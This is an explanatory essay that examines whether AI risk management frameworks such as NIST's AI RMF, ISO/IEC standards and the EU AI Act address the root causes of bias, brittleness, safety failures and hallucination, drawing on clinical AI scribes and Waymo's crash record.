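# Whether risk management frameworks can address root causes of bias, brittleness and unreliability in AI

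## Four kinds of failure and what risk management means

A risk management framework for artificial intelligence (AI) sets out how an organisation should identify, measure, reduce and monitor the risks of the AI systems it builds or uses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary one, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, in 2023. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes others, and the European Union's AI Act makes some of the same duties legally binding. Organisations that follow these documents try to reduce harm to a level they can accept. People who study AI disagree about whether this work also addresses the reasons AI systems fail.

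The disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to use a system. A hospital thinking of buying software to draft clinical notes would be the deployer, and the company that built the underlying model is the developer. If the developer can remove the causes of the software's failures, the hospital can demand a fix or wait for the next version. If the hospital can only limit the damage, it has to pay for checking for as long as it uses the software. And if some failures are inherent in the method, no new version will end them, and the hospital has to decide which tasks not to give the software.

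### Four classes of failure

Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats, or performs for, different groups of people. NIST distinguishes systemic bias, which enters through institutions and the wider society; statistical bias, which often comes from unrepresentative samples; and human-cognitive bias in how people interpret a system's output. None of these requires anyone to be prejudiced. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that current systems perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data. Bias can also go unmeasured. Ontario's government adopted a facial recognition service to verify residents' identities for online public services. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that one of the vendor's tests covered only 214 people, a group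 that the vendor's own report described as too small and not diverse enough. The audit did not find that the service rejects one group more than another, but the tests were too weak to show whether it does.

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when inputs differ slightly, or in some unexpected way, from those a system handles well. AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the notes, may be an example. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some were telephone consultations, where nobody can examine the patient, but two of the three products wrote notes for such calls that included a physical examination. During one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still had an examination section, with a description of the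 rash. Perhaps the products fit every conversation to the pattern of a face-to-face visit, but the audit did not test that explanation.

A safety failure is harmful or unauthorised behaviour by a system, rather than just a wrong answer. The Auditor General of Ontario recounts that in September 2024 an AI transcription tool that an Ontario hospital had not approved recorded a meeting at which staff discussed patients, then automatically sent its notes to current and former staff. The harm came from where the software sent the notes, even if every word in them was accurate. AI agents, which take actions on a computer rather than only producing text, leave more room for such failures because the damage may come before anyone can step in.

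Hallucination, which some official documents call confabulation, is a fluent false statement presented as true. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found a fabricated claim of drug use in a medical letter. Ontario's auditors found similar errors in a test that the province's purchasing agency had given bidders, using two simulated recordings. Of the 20 scribes the agency later approved, 9 added material that nobody had spoken, including orders for blood tests and a statement that there were "no masses found", and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.

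Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that those tests took place several years ago and that newer systems are better. That may be right, but the problem persists. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes they collected in June and August 2026. The figure was still 24.8% after they excluded invented identities and dates, details that a link to the patient's record would have supplied. In England, the patient watchdog Healthwatch England also found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Stanciuc counted 27 such products in use, none of them regulated as a medical device.

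The classes overlap. If an AI scribe records an examination that never took place, the error is a hallucination and possibly a sign of brittleness. If it gets more words wrong for some accents than for others, those errors are also a form of bias. All four kinds of failure can make a system unreliable, meaning that it does not perform correctly and consistently over repeated use in stated conditions. They are still worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

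### How a model learns from data

A deep-learning model, the kind behind modern chatbots and scribes, gets its behaviour from examples rather than from instructions that a person wrote, as an ordinary program does. It consists of layers of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with a target and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For a language model, the target is the next word in a piece of text (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). The model assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, and the error is measured as −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is high and very large when *p* is low. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples in a stage called pre-training. In post-training they adjust the weights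 further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify.

Much of the dispute about causes concerns two features of training. The pre-training penalty depends on how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. The model also gets many more corrections on frequent patterns than on rare ones. Suppose a patient's record lists the diabetes drug metformin without a dose. Because "500 mg" often comes straight after the drug's name in the training text, the model may give those words a high probability whatever this patient takes. Eyal Klang, a researcher at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, drew a similar lesson from tests in which models accepted false medical claims, saying that the way a claim is written mattered more than whether it was correct (quoted in HIT Consultant, 2026). Developers can reward correct answers directly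 in post-training, but how far this can offset the problem is one of the main points in dispute.

### Risk and the stages of managing it

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. Some general standards use the word more broadly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts an ISO definition, which covers any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects, with the narrower definition in safety standards, which covers the likelihood and severity of harm. The narrower definition is the useful one for failures.

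Failures can be frequent without most of them being severe. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined summaries of 100 emergency visits written by GPT-4, now an old model. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of the summaries, but the average error scored only 0.57 on a seven-point scale of potential harm. Three errors, however, scored four or more, the range that begins at potential for permanent harm, so an average can be low even when a few cases carry most of the danger.

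Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages. A hospital using an AI assistant to summarise patient records would go through them roughly as follows. In planning, it decides what the assistant is for and how many wrong doses it will tolerate, and how serious they can be. In identification, it looks for sources of risk and the events they could lead to, such as a nurse acting on a dose that no doctor prescribed. In analysis, it estimates how likely and severe those events are. In evaluation, it compares the estimates with the tolerance it set in planning and decides whether to go ahead. In mitigation, it reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

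The analysis stage is difficult because the measured error rate depends on the standard used to judge errors. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction to the AI reviewer that judged candidate errors, the share it confirmed rose from 9.3% under a strict standard to 79.0% under a lenient one. A hospital's tolerance of one bad note in twenty therefore has no definite meaning until the hospital also specifies how to count bad notes.

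The risk left after these measures is called residual risk. It does not mean that the process has gone wrong, since NIST accepts that "not all incidents and failures can be eliminated". Mitigation ends when the remaining risk is acceptable, whether or not its causes have been addressed. A hospital can therefore meet its target either by hiring more people to check summaries or by using a better model. It may identify causes earlier, when it looks for sources of risk, but still choose to work around them.

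### Symptoms, root causes and inherent limits

People often confuse three responses to a failure, because any of them can reduce the number of incidents in a monthly report. Controlling a symptom means making the resulting harm less likely or less severe without removing what causes the failure. Removing a root cause means removing a condition so that a whole class of failures stops recurring. Accepting an inherent limit means recognising that nobody can fully remove a failure while keeping a given method or goal, and planning around it.

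The record-summarising assistant can show the difference, and such assistants are already in use. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which lets clinicians at Stanford Medicine question a language model that has access to the patient's record. Based on 719 summaries from late 2025, the study estimates an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it) per summary. Typical errors in the pilot included confused numbers, such as laboratory values. Access to the record therefore did not eliminate errors. The study gives no separate rate for invented doses, so this illustrative example assumes an assistant that writes 1,000 summaries a day, 20 of which contain an invented dose.

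Having clinicians compare each summary with the record controls the symptom. If they catch 18 of the 20 invented doses, two a day still get through, and the assistant will produce another 20 tomorrow. Pharmacy software that blocks dangerously high doses would also control the symptom, by reducing the severity of harm. The assistant would still invent doses, but the worst of them would do less harm.

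Evidence on how well such checking works in practice is mixed. Stanford University (2026) reported that AI-written discharge summaries in a small hospital pilot were safe, with rare errors. However, Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* reports that physicians reviewing 100 summaries found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, with no severe harm. These physicians had been told to look for errors, which probably made them more careful than a tired doctor at the end of a shift. But Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a study at NYU Langone Health in New York in which junior doctors edited AI-written summaries less than physician-written ones, although senior doctors found more errors in the AI versions. This tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes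 is called automation bias. Checking is also difficult because a summary saves time by sparing the clinician from reading the whole record, but the clinician can't tell an invented dose from a real one without opening that record.

Changing how the model is trained addresses a cause of the failure. The developer could reward the model for writing that the record contains no dose, a form of abstention, and penalise it for supplying a number. Suppose this cut invented doses from 20 a day to 5. If clinicians still caught nine in ten, one would get through every two days. But if they came to trust the better assistant and caught only half, 2.5 a day would get through, compared with 2 a day before the improvement. The developer also could not yet claim to have removed the root cause, because that would require the whole class of failure to stop, including for unfamiliar drugs and for invented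 allergies. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that existing techniques lower failure rates but do not yet ensure the reliability that critical uses need.

Some measures fall near the boundary between repairing a cause and controlling a symptom. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that when researchers put made-up medical terms into questions, a short safety reminder in the prompt cut the resulting errors nearly in half. The reminder controls symptoms, since it leaves the model's weights unchanged and roughly half the errors remained, but it can look like a repair because it operates inside the software.

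Barring the use means accepting a limit. The hospital could forbid the assistant to write doses and have ordinary software copy them from the prescribing system. Invented doses would disappear from the summaries because the model would no longer write them. The hospital would be accepting a limit of one method, a language model composing doses as free text, and need not conclude that machines can never handle doses. It also doesn't need proof that the failure is permanent. It may be enough that nobody can yet show the failure has gone. If the hospital mistakes a fixable fault for a limit, it gives up a useful tool. The opposite mistake exposes patients to the fault while the hospital waits for a version that will never come.

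A hospital could reach any of these decisions while following a risk management framework, so the dispute is about how much the available responses can achieve. Some people think organisations can keep harm acceptably low without removing its causes, provided they measure failures and keep their controls working. Others think the failures are inherent in learning statistical patterns from data and will last as long as developers rely on that method. A third group is more hopeful and attributes the failures to particular choices in training and testing, which developers can change. A fourth group attributes them to the organisations and societies that supply the data, set the incentives and choose the uses, and expects technical fixes to fall short until those change.

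## What the main frameworks say about causes

The main frameworks differ in how they treat the choice between repairing a cause, controlling a symptom and refusing a use. ISO ranks redesign above other controls, NIST lists the options without ranking them, and the European Union forbids some uses.

The texts also differ in legal force. NIST's 2023 framework and its 2024 companion for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) are voluntary. ISO publishes its technology standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and an organisation has to follow them only if a contract or a law requires it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is law, though many of its duties do not apply yet. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, wrote its late-2026 framework for the examiners who inspect them.

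### Diagnosis and remedy in the NIST texts

NIST's framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and decides who is responsible for what. Under Map, it identifies a system's purpose, the people it affects and the limits of its knowledge. Under Measure, it tests the system before and after release. Under Manage, it decides whether to go ahead and how to respond to the risks it found. The functions are not a fixed sequence or a checklist, and Govern applies throughout the other three.

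NIST discusses causes mainly under Map, the function meant to help organisations find risks and "broader contributing factors". An appendix lists possible factors. Training data may become outdated or may not represent the setting where people use the system. Changes during training, intended or not, can alter how the system performs. Developers have trouble predicting how large pre-trained models will fail, and the methods for testing ordinary software are poorly suited to AI. A hospital would know from this list to ask the vendor of an AI scribe which accents, clinics and kinds of consultation the training data covered.

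However, the framework does not attach a particular remedy to any item on the list. Organisations are to rank risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available, and their options include mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting a risk. Retraining a model on better data and paying a second person to check its notes would both be mitigation. NIST advises that attention to safety from the earliest design stage can prevent failures, but it sets no general order of preference among these responses. The phrase "root cause" does not appear in the document.

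NIST writes that risk management can help people "account for the inherent limitations and uncertainties in their models and systems". Accounting for a limitation means planning around it, so NIST evidently does not expect every weakness to go away. But it never lists the inherent limitations or says whether they belong only to an organisation's current models or to anything that learns from data. NIST presents its statement that not all failures can be eliminated as advice about resources, since an organisation that tries to remove every risk may neglect the serious ones. Neither passage is evidence that deep learning has permanent defects, and someone who thinks hallucination is curable could accept both.

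The companion document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is more definite. It states that confabulations are "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", because these models produce outputs that approximate the statistical distribution of their training data, as a language model does when it predicts the next word. This explanation places the cause in the design, so one might expect the remedies to concern design as well.

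The actions NIST labels for confabulation mostly do not address its cause. They include setting minimum performance thresholds before approving a system, checking the sources and citations in its output, testing it in realistic conditions, and not judging its abilities from a few anecdotes. NIST also suggests comparing models on standard tests before choosing one to train further or connect to a store of documents. These steps could help a hospital notice invented doses, pick the assistant that invents the fewest, or reject every candidate. But none of them changes the training target, which NIST identifies as the source of the problem. Rewarding abstention during training would come closer. The nearest advice in the Govern tables is to define which kinds of query a system should refuse, but that means refusing by topic, whereas abstention depends on the model's confidence in a particular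 answer.

The mismatch exists partly because the public working group that informed the document concentrated on governance, records of where content comes from, testing before release and disclosure of incidents, which left little room for training methods. Another reason is that many of the document's users buy their models rather than build them. A hospital cannot change a vendor's training target, but it can set a threshold and hold the vendor to it. The gap matters more for developers, who learn from the document why a model confabulates but get little help building a different one.

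NIST gets further on bias than on confabulation. It suggests checking whether training data are complete and balanced across groups, and whether a feature such as dialect stands in for group membership. To reduce bias, it mentions re-sampling, which changes how often examples appear in the data, and adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs chosen to bring out its weaknesses. These measures act on the data and the model. The difference may be that an auditor can count the people missing from a dataset, while NIST attributes confabulation to the prediction of likely text itself, which counting the data would not reveal.

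### Duties to look for causes

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes a similar concern with data a legal duty for providers (roughly, developers) of high-risk systems. These are systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, and systems that form part of certain regulated products. The data used to train and test them must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also state what they assume the data measure, examine the data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or rights, and take steps to prevent and correct those biases.

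The facial recognition test on 214 people in Ontario would be hard to defend under such a rule, although the Act does not class software that only verifies a person's identity as high-risk. Article 10 is strongest on statistical bias, where a sample leaves people out. It has less effect on bias that is recorded in accurate data. If doctors at a hospital used to refer fewer women than men with the same symptoms for a heart scan, a model trained on a complete and error-free file of those referrals will learn to do the same. The provider would have to look for this problem, but collecting more of the same records would not solve it.

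ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, more explicitly requires organisations to identify causes. This management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. According to *Nonconformity and corrective action*, a guide from the compliance company Cyberday, an organisation that finds a nonconformity must identify the root causes, look for similar weaknesses elsewhere, take corrective action in proportion to the effects, and confirm that the action worked. ISMS.online, another compliance company, describes much the same sequence, starting with immediate steps to contain the problem.

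This rule requires a search for causes only when there is a "nonconformity", which in ISO's vocabulary means a failure to meet a requirement. If the hospital's own policy allows 25 invented doses a day, the assistant that invents 20 conforms, and those doses do not by themselves trigger a search. If the policy allows only 10, the hospital has to look for causes, but it may well stop at an organisational one. It might conclude that nobody tested the assistant on patients with long medication lists, and add such a test to its procedures. That would be a real improvement, and an auditor could reasonably accept it, even if the model went on inventing doses at the same rate.

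The AI Act's duty to investigate causes depends less on an organisation's own rules. Under Article 20, a provider that learns its high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or rights must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported the problem if there was one, and inform the authorities. If the system does not comply with the Act, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. But a provider may find a cause it cannot remove. For example, a company that sells a triage tool may trace an error to a general-purpose model it licenses from someone else, and may only be able to correct the error by filtering the output.

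### Safe design, then guards, then warnings

The clearest rule about which controls to prefer comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which is written for people who draft safety standards for products of every kind. It puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Measures built into a product tend to keep working, whereas even a well-designed guard can fail or be bypassed, and users may ignore instructions. Under the guide, guards are for hazards that design cannot reasonably remove or reduce far enough, and information must not replace safe design or guards.

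A notice on the assistant's screen that summaries may contain errors would be information, the weakest kind of control. Pharmacy software that blocks dangerously high doses would be a guard. The clinician's check is harder to classify. ISO/IEC counts supervision and the organisation of work among the ways to reduce risk, but a check, like an instruction, works only if people carry it out properly. Automation bias, as among the junior doctors at NYU Langone, is one reason they may not.

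ISO/IEC defines safe design as eliminating hazards or reducing risks by changing a product's design or operating characteristics. Retraining the model would qualify if it led to fewer invented doses, but so would forbidding the assistant to write doses at all. The ban arguably ranks higher in the order of controls, because it removes the hazard from the summaries, while retraining might still leave five invented doses a day. The order therefore favours removing the source of harm, whether or not anyone has understood or repaired the model, and a hospital could satisfy it completely with a model that is just as prone to inventing doses as before.

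This is a strength for a narrow tool, because designers can often remove the few dangerous functions. It helps less with a general-purpose chatbot, whose hazards come from the same free-form text that makes it useful. Developers of chatbots therefore rely heavily on guards, including filters and trained refusals. NIST reported in June 2026 that one of its scientists had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt written to defeat it.

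Article 9 of the AI Act puts nearly the same order into law. The provider of a high-risk system must eliminate or reduce identified risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. It must add suitable controls for risks that cannot be eliminated, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The wording does not mention cost, whereas ISO/IEC counts cost-effectiveness among the factors that determine how much risk is tolerable. But a provider can comply by reducing a risk without eliminating it, and what is feasible depends on the methods that exist, so Article 9 does not require a language model that never hallucinates if nobody knows how to build one.

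The same article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. Read strictly, it excludes any failure that none of these measures can address, which is an odd result for anyone worried about inherent limits. The gap may be small in practice, because a provider can nearly always supply some information about a failure. Still, the limit suggests that legislators meant the article for risks a provider can act on, and left the rest to other parts of the Act.

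### How much risk may remain

After a developer has reduced risks as far as it can through design, Article 9 requires the residual risk, both for each hazard and overall, to be "judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no number for acceptable risk, and the provider makes the first judgement. However, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it fixed in advance, which at least prevents it from choosing them after seeing the results.

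Article 15 adds that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust to an "appropriate" level and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy level in the instructions for use. On brittleness, the Act requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and it lets providers achieve robustness through backups and fail-safe plans. A triage tool that hands unfamiliar cases to a nurse might therefore meet the requirement, even though its model is no better at handling them. This could be adequate for the patient, provided the tool recognises which cases are unfamiliar.

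NIST does not set a risk tolerance. It says organisations should follow any legal or professional rules for their field and, where there are none, define a reasonable tolerance themselves. Two hospitals could therefore both follow the framework, measure the same error rate in the same assistant, and reach opposite decisions about whether to deploy it. NIST admits that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not worked out how to specify risk tolerances. It also notes that residual risk falls directly on users and affected communities, which in this example include the hospitals' patients.

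Guide 51 bases the tolerable level of risk on society's current values and calls for a review of that level when advances in technology or knowledge make improvements economically feasible. If a new training method halved the number of invented doses at modest cost, last year's tolerable rate might no longer be tolerable. This is probably the best link in any of these texts between acceptable risk and progress on causes. NIST also expects tolerances to change over time, but does not call for revisiting them when better methods appear.

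The OCC starts from consequences. Its framework concerns "Super Intelligence" (SI), which it defines as the technologies that US law previously called AI, together with their promise and potential. This differs from "superintelligence" in older writing on AI, which means a machine far more capable than any human. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order, signed on 29 September, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and US agencies now use the new term. In October, for example, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) listed super intelligence alongside cybersecurity and privacy as a field in which organisations manage technology risk.

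The OCC's main principle is that controls should be stronger where failure or misuse could have worse consequences. Examiners may classify a use by those consequences, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rule-based program that can start payments may pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

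That is a sensible way to allocate an examiner's attention, and it works even when nobody knows why a model fails. It also means the same model, with the same defects, may face tight restrictions in one department and light ones in another. A bank can lower the risk of a use by removing the system's authority to act, without changing the model. The framework does cover data governance, testing and independent validation, so an examiner can ask about causes. But the OCC does not treat SI as a separate category of risk. The bank manages a flaw in a lending model as credit risk or compliance risk, alongside flaws unrelated to machine learning.

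### When the answer is no

Although NIST's framework is voluntary, it says that an organisation whose system poses an unacceptable risk, such as severe harm that has already begun or the prospect of a catastrophe, should safely stop both building and using it "until risks can be sufficiently managed". But each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, and so decides when a risk has become unacceptable. Work can also resume once the risks are sufficiently managed, even if nobody has found their cause.

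The framework also includes less drastic ways to avoid or stop using an AI system. After Map, an organisation should know enough to make a first decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. Under Manage, it decides again, considering whether the system achieves its purpose. NIST also tells organisations to consider viable non-AI alternatives and to have ways of switching off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. Considering alternatives may be the most useful of these steps for a hospital, which could instead use software that copies doses from the prescribing system. A buyer is more likely to think of that option before signing a contract than after.

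The OCC's framework for banks starts with a system's purpose and the actions it may take. A bank can therefore approve only some actions, for example by letting an agent flag a suspicious payment but not block it. More serious consequences may justify tighter limits on what the agent does alone. The framework guides supervisors' judgement and does not list forbidden uses.

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain practices however well a provider manages them. It prohibits social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm, systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour and cause significant harm, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. These bans have little to do with technical failure. Such a social scoring system would be illegal even if it made no mistakes, because the legislators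 objected to its purpose.

The ban on inferring people's emotions at work and in education is a partial exception. In the Act's preamble, the legislators point to an imbalance of power between the people using such systems and the people subject to them. They also cite serious doubts about the science, because emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and the systems have limited reliability and do not generalise well. A technical weakness was therefore part of the reason to forbid a use, instead of a reason to demand a better product. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, and emotion recognition remains legal in most other settings, subject to the rules for high-risk systems. The Act does not similarly ban language models from any task on the grounds that they hallucinate.

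### Revisions and delays

Several of these texts are changing or have yet to take effect. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise its framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks in March 2026, and in August it still described the new version on its website as in progress.

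The order is more likely to affect the discussion of bias than the four functions, the treatment of risk tolerance or the clause on halting development, none of which it mentions. The 2023 text connects fairness with "equality and equity", and one part of Govern gives priority to diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks. NIST could delete those phrases and keep its account of systemic bias, or it could read the instruction more broadly and cut that account too. The framework would then still cover unrepresentative samples but give users less guidance on biased institutions.

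EU legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, including those in Articles 9, 10 and 15. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a European hospital can model its contracts on Article 9, but it cannot rely on the article as a duty already in force.

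Late technical standards were a main reason for the postponement. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the first set by April 2025. They missed that date, released a draft on quality management for comment in October 2025, and set a new target of late 2026 for the main standards. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists a 2026 European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, but adoption as a European standard does not by itself bring the presumption. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers how an organisation is run, so following it would not settle whether a particular product is safe enough.

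The harmonised standards matter for causes because they could define "technically feasible" and "acceptable" in practical terms. A standard might specify which changes to data and training a provider has to try before relying on human checks, or it might require only that the provider record how it decided.

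## The case for managing failures without removing their causes

A standard has less reason to push developers towards better training if organisations can get enough safety without it. Those who think this is possible point to the rest of engineering, which has never had faultless parts. Aircraft engines sometimes fail, so manufacturers design twin-engined airliners to keep flying on one engine. A hospital's generator starts when mains power fails, whatever the cause. On this view, a model that sometimes invents a dose is another unreliable part, and what matters to patients is how often an invented dose gets past the other safeguards and does harm.

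The case for managing failures without removing their causes is strongest when nobody understands the failure. Finding the cause may take years, but pharmacy software can already block dangerous doses, whatever led the model to write them. A deployer can also install that software without the developer's help. Some safety researchers even doubt that complex accidents have a root cause.

### Building a safe system from fallible parts

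The simplest way to manage failures is to restrict the conditions in which a system operates. Makers of driverless cars call these conditions the operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas and weather in which the car may drive itself. Regulators require a company to get permission before enlarging its domain. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), for example, approved a new passenger safety plan from the robotaxi company Waymo because the company was expanding its domain. A hospital could similarly limit its AI assistant to summarising the records of adult inpatients.

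Redundancy means giving the same job to more than one part, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal an organisation might set in planning. A hospital that adopted this goal could not let a dose go straight from the model to a nurse.

Monitoring checks single outputs, or the error rate over time, for signs that something has gone wrong. When it finds one, the system needs a safe state to fall back to. A clinical assistant, for example, could leave the dose blank and show the clinician the original record. Abstention builds a similar fallback into the model itself.

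A state that is safe for one machine may not be safe when many enter it at once. A self-driving car that cannot interpret its surroundings can usually stop. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions videos of Waymo's cars stopping at intersections during a power outage. An outage affects every car in the area at once, and a row of stationary cars can block other traffic, including ambulances.

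The safety case ties these measures together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system "is safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The hospital's top claim might be that the assistant is safe enough for drafting summaries on adult wards. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that pharmacy software stops 99% of dangerous doses, each backed by test results. A critic can then challenge a particular claim instead of arguing about whether AI is safe in general. The hospital doesn't have to explain why the model invents doses, though an explanation would be good evidence.

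### What a second check is worth

Suppose two checks on the assistant's doses each miss 1 error in 100. If the misses are independent, both checks miss the same error with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Engineers like redundancy because two mediocre checks can together make a very good one.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses come from a cause that makes both checks fail. These shared misses occur with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each check's other misses have probability 0.009, and they coincide only by chance, with probability 0.009² = 0.000081. In total, about 0.0011 of errors get past both checks, or roughly 1 in 925. That is almost eleven times the rate for independent checks, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine in ten of the errors that get through.

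A third check with the same weakness would hardly help. Together, the three would still miss about 1 error in 1,000, whereas three independent checks would miss 1 in a million. Halving the overlap between the original two, from a tenth to a twentieth, would bring the rate to about 1 in 1,700. The hospital would therefore do better to replace one check with a different kind than to add another of the same kind. But choosing checks that are different enough requires some understanding of why each one fails, so managing failures still involves studying their causes, even if it doesn't require eliminating them.

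Failures to catch an invented dose could easily have a shared cause of this sort. A language model tends to supply the usual dose, which is also the one a tired clinician is least likely to question. Pharmacy software that looks only for dangerously high doses would pass it too. Software that compared the dose with the patient's prescription would not have that weakness.

A second language model is an inexpensive way to check the first and can read free text, but shared mistakes can limit its value. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often different models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong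 options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, underlying architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Some of the agreement among accurate models may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, but that is unlikely to explain the pattern, which also appeared when 20 models rated job applicants' résumés.

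These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they are different from the "tenth" in the arithmetic above. They matter most to a hospital that uses disagreement between two models as its alarm, because at 60% agreement most joint errors would not trigger it. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A hospital that relied on a strong model to audit a weaker one could therefore put a falsely low error rate into its safety case.

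*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 leading models and found that the best ones increasingly fail alike on open-ended tasks. Voting among models does not help when all of them get a question wrong, so the paper recommends choosing models that fail differently rather than simply adding more or stronger ones. Its tasks had answers that a program could verify, and it is not yet known whether the result extends to free-form writing such as clinical summaries.

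A job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually try another, but shared errors can also remove this informal safeguard. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' preferences had been random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview. When each employer ranked applicants with a language model picked at random, the figure was around 20%. Part of the gap is legitimate, because the employers all had the same job description and some applicants were presumably unsuitable for it. But an applicant whom the models misjudged in the same way would have had no other employer to try.

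### The driverless-car record

Waymo's robotaxis are probably the best evidence that people can manage a fallible learned system well enough to trust it with lives. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Their rate of crashes causing any injury was 0.67 per million miles, 82% lower than the human rate of 3.77.

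The comparison is fairly careful. Waymo counts its own crashes from reports it must file under federal rules, regardless of who was at fault. The human rates come from police records in the same counties, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% go unreported. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious crashes, so that comparison probably favours human drivers slightly, if anything.

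The human benchmark leaves out freeways, though, and none of the cities gets much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a system could beat it and still be less safe than a careful driver. Waymo says it uses a model of a sober, attentive driver as a tougher standard when testing how its software avoids collisions. The record contains only about three serious crashes, too few to support a separate conclusion about deaths.

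An independent study supports the general finding but shows a smaller effect. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers reviewed the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had these crashes 68% less often than human drivers, and those with injuries 81% less often. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher.

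IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. One of those companies, Cruise, lost its California permits to deploy its cars and to test them without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo's success therefore does not show that the same tools work for every company that adopts them. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the tools, because Waymo keeps changing its driving software, and some of those changes may well have removed causes of crashes.

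### What the recalls add

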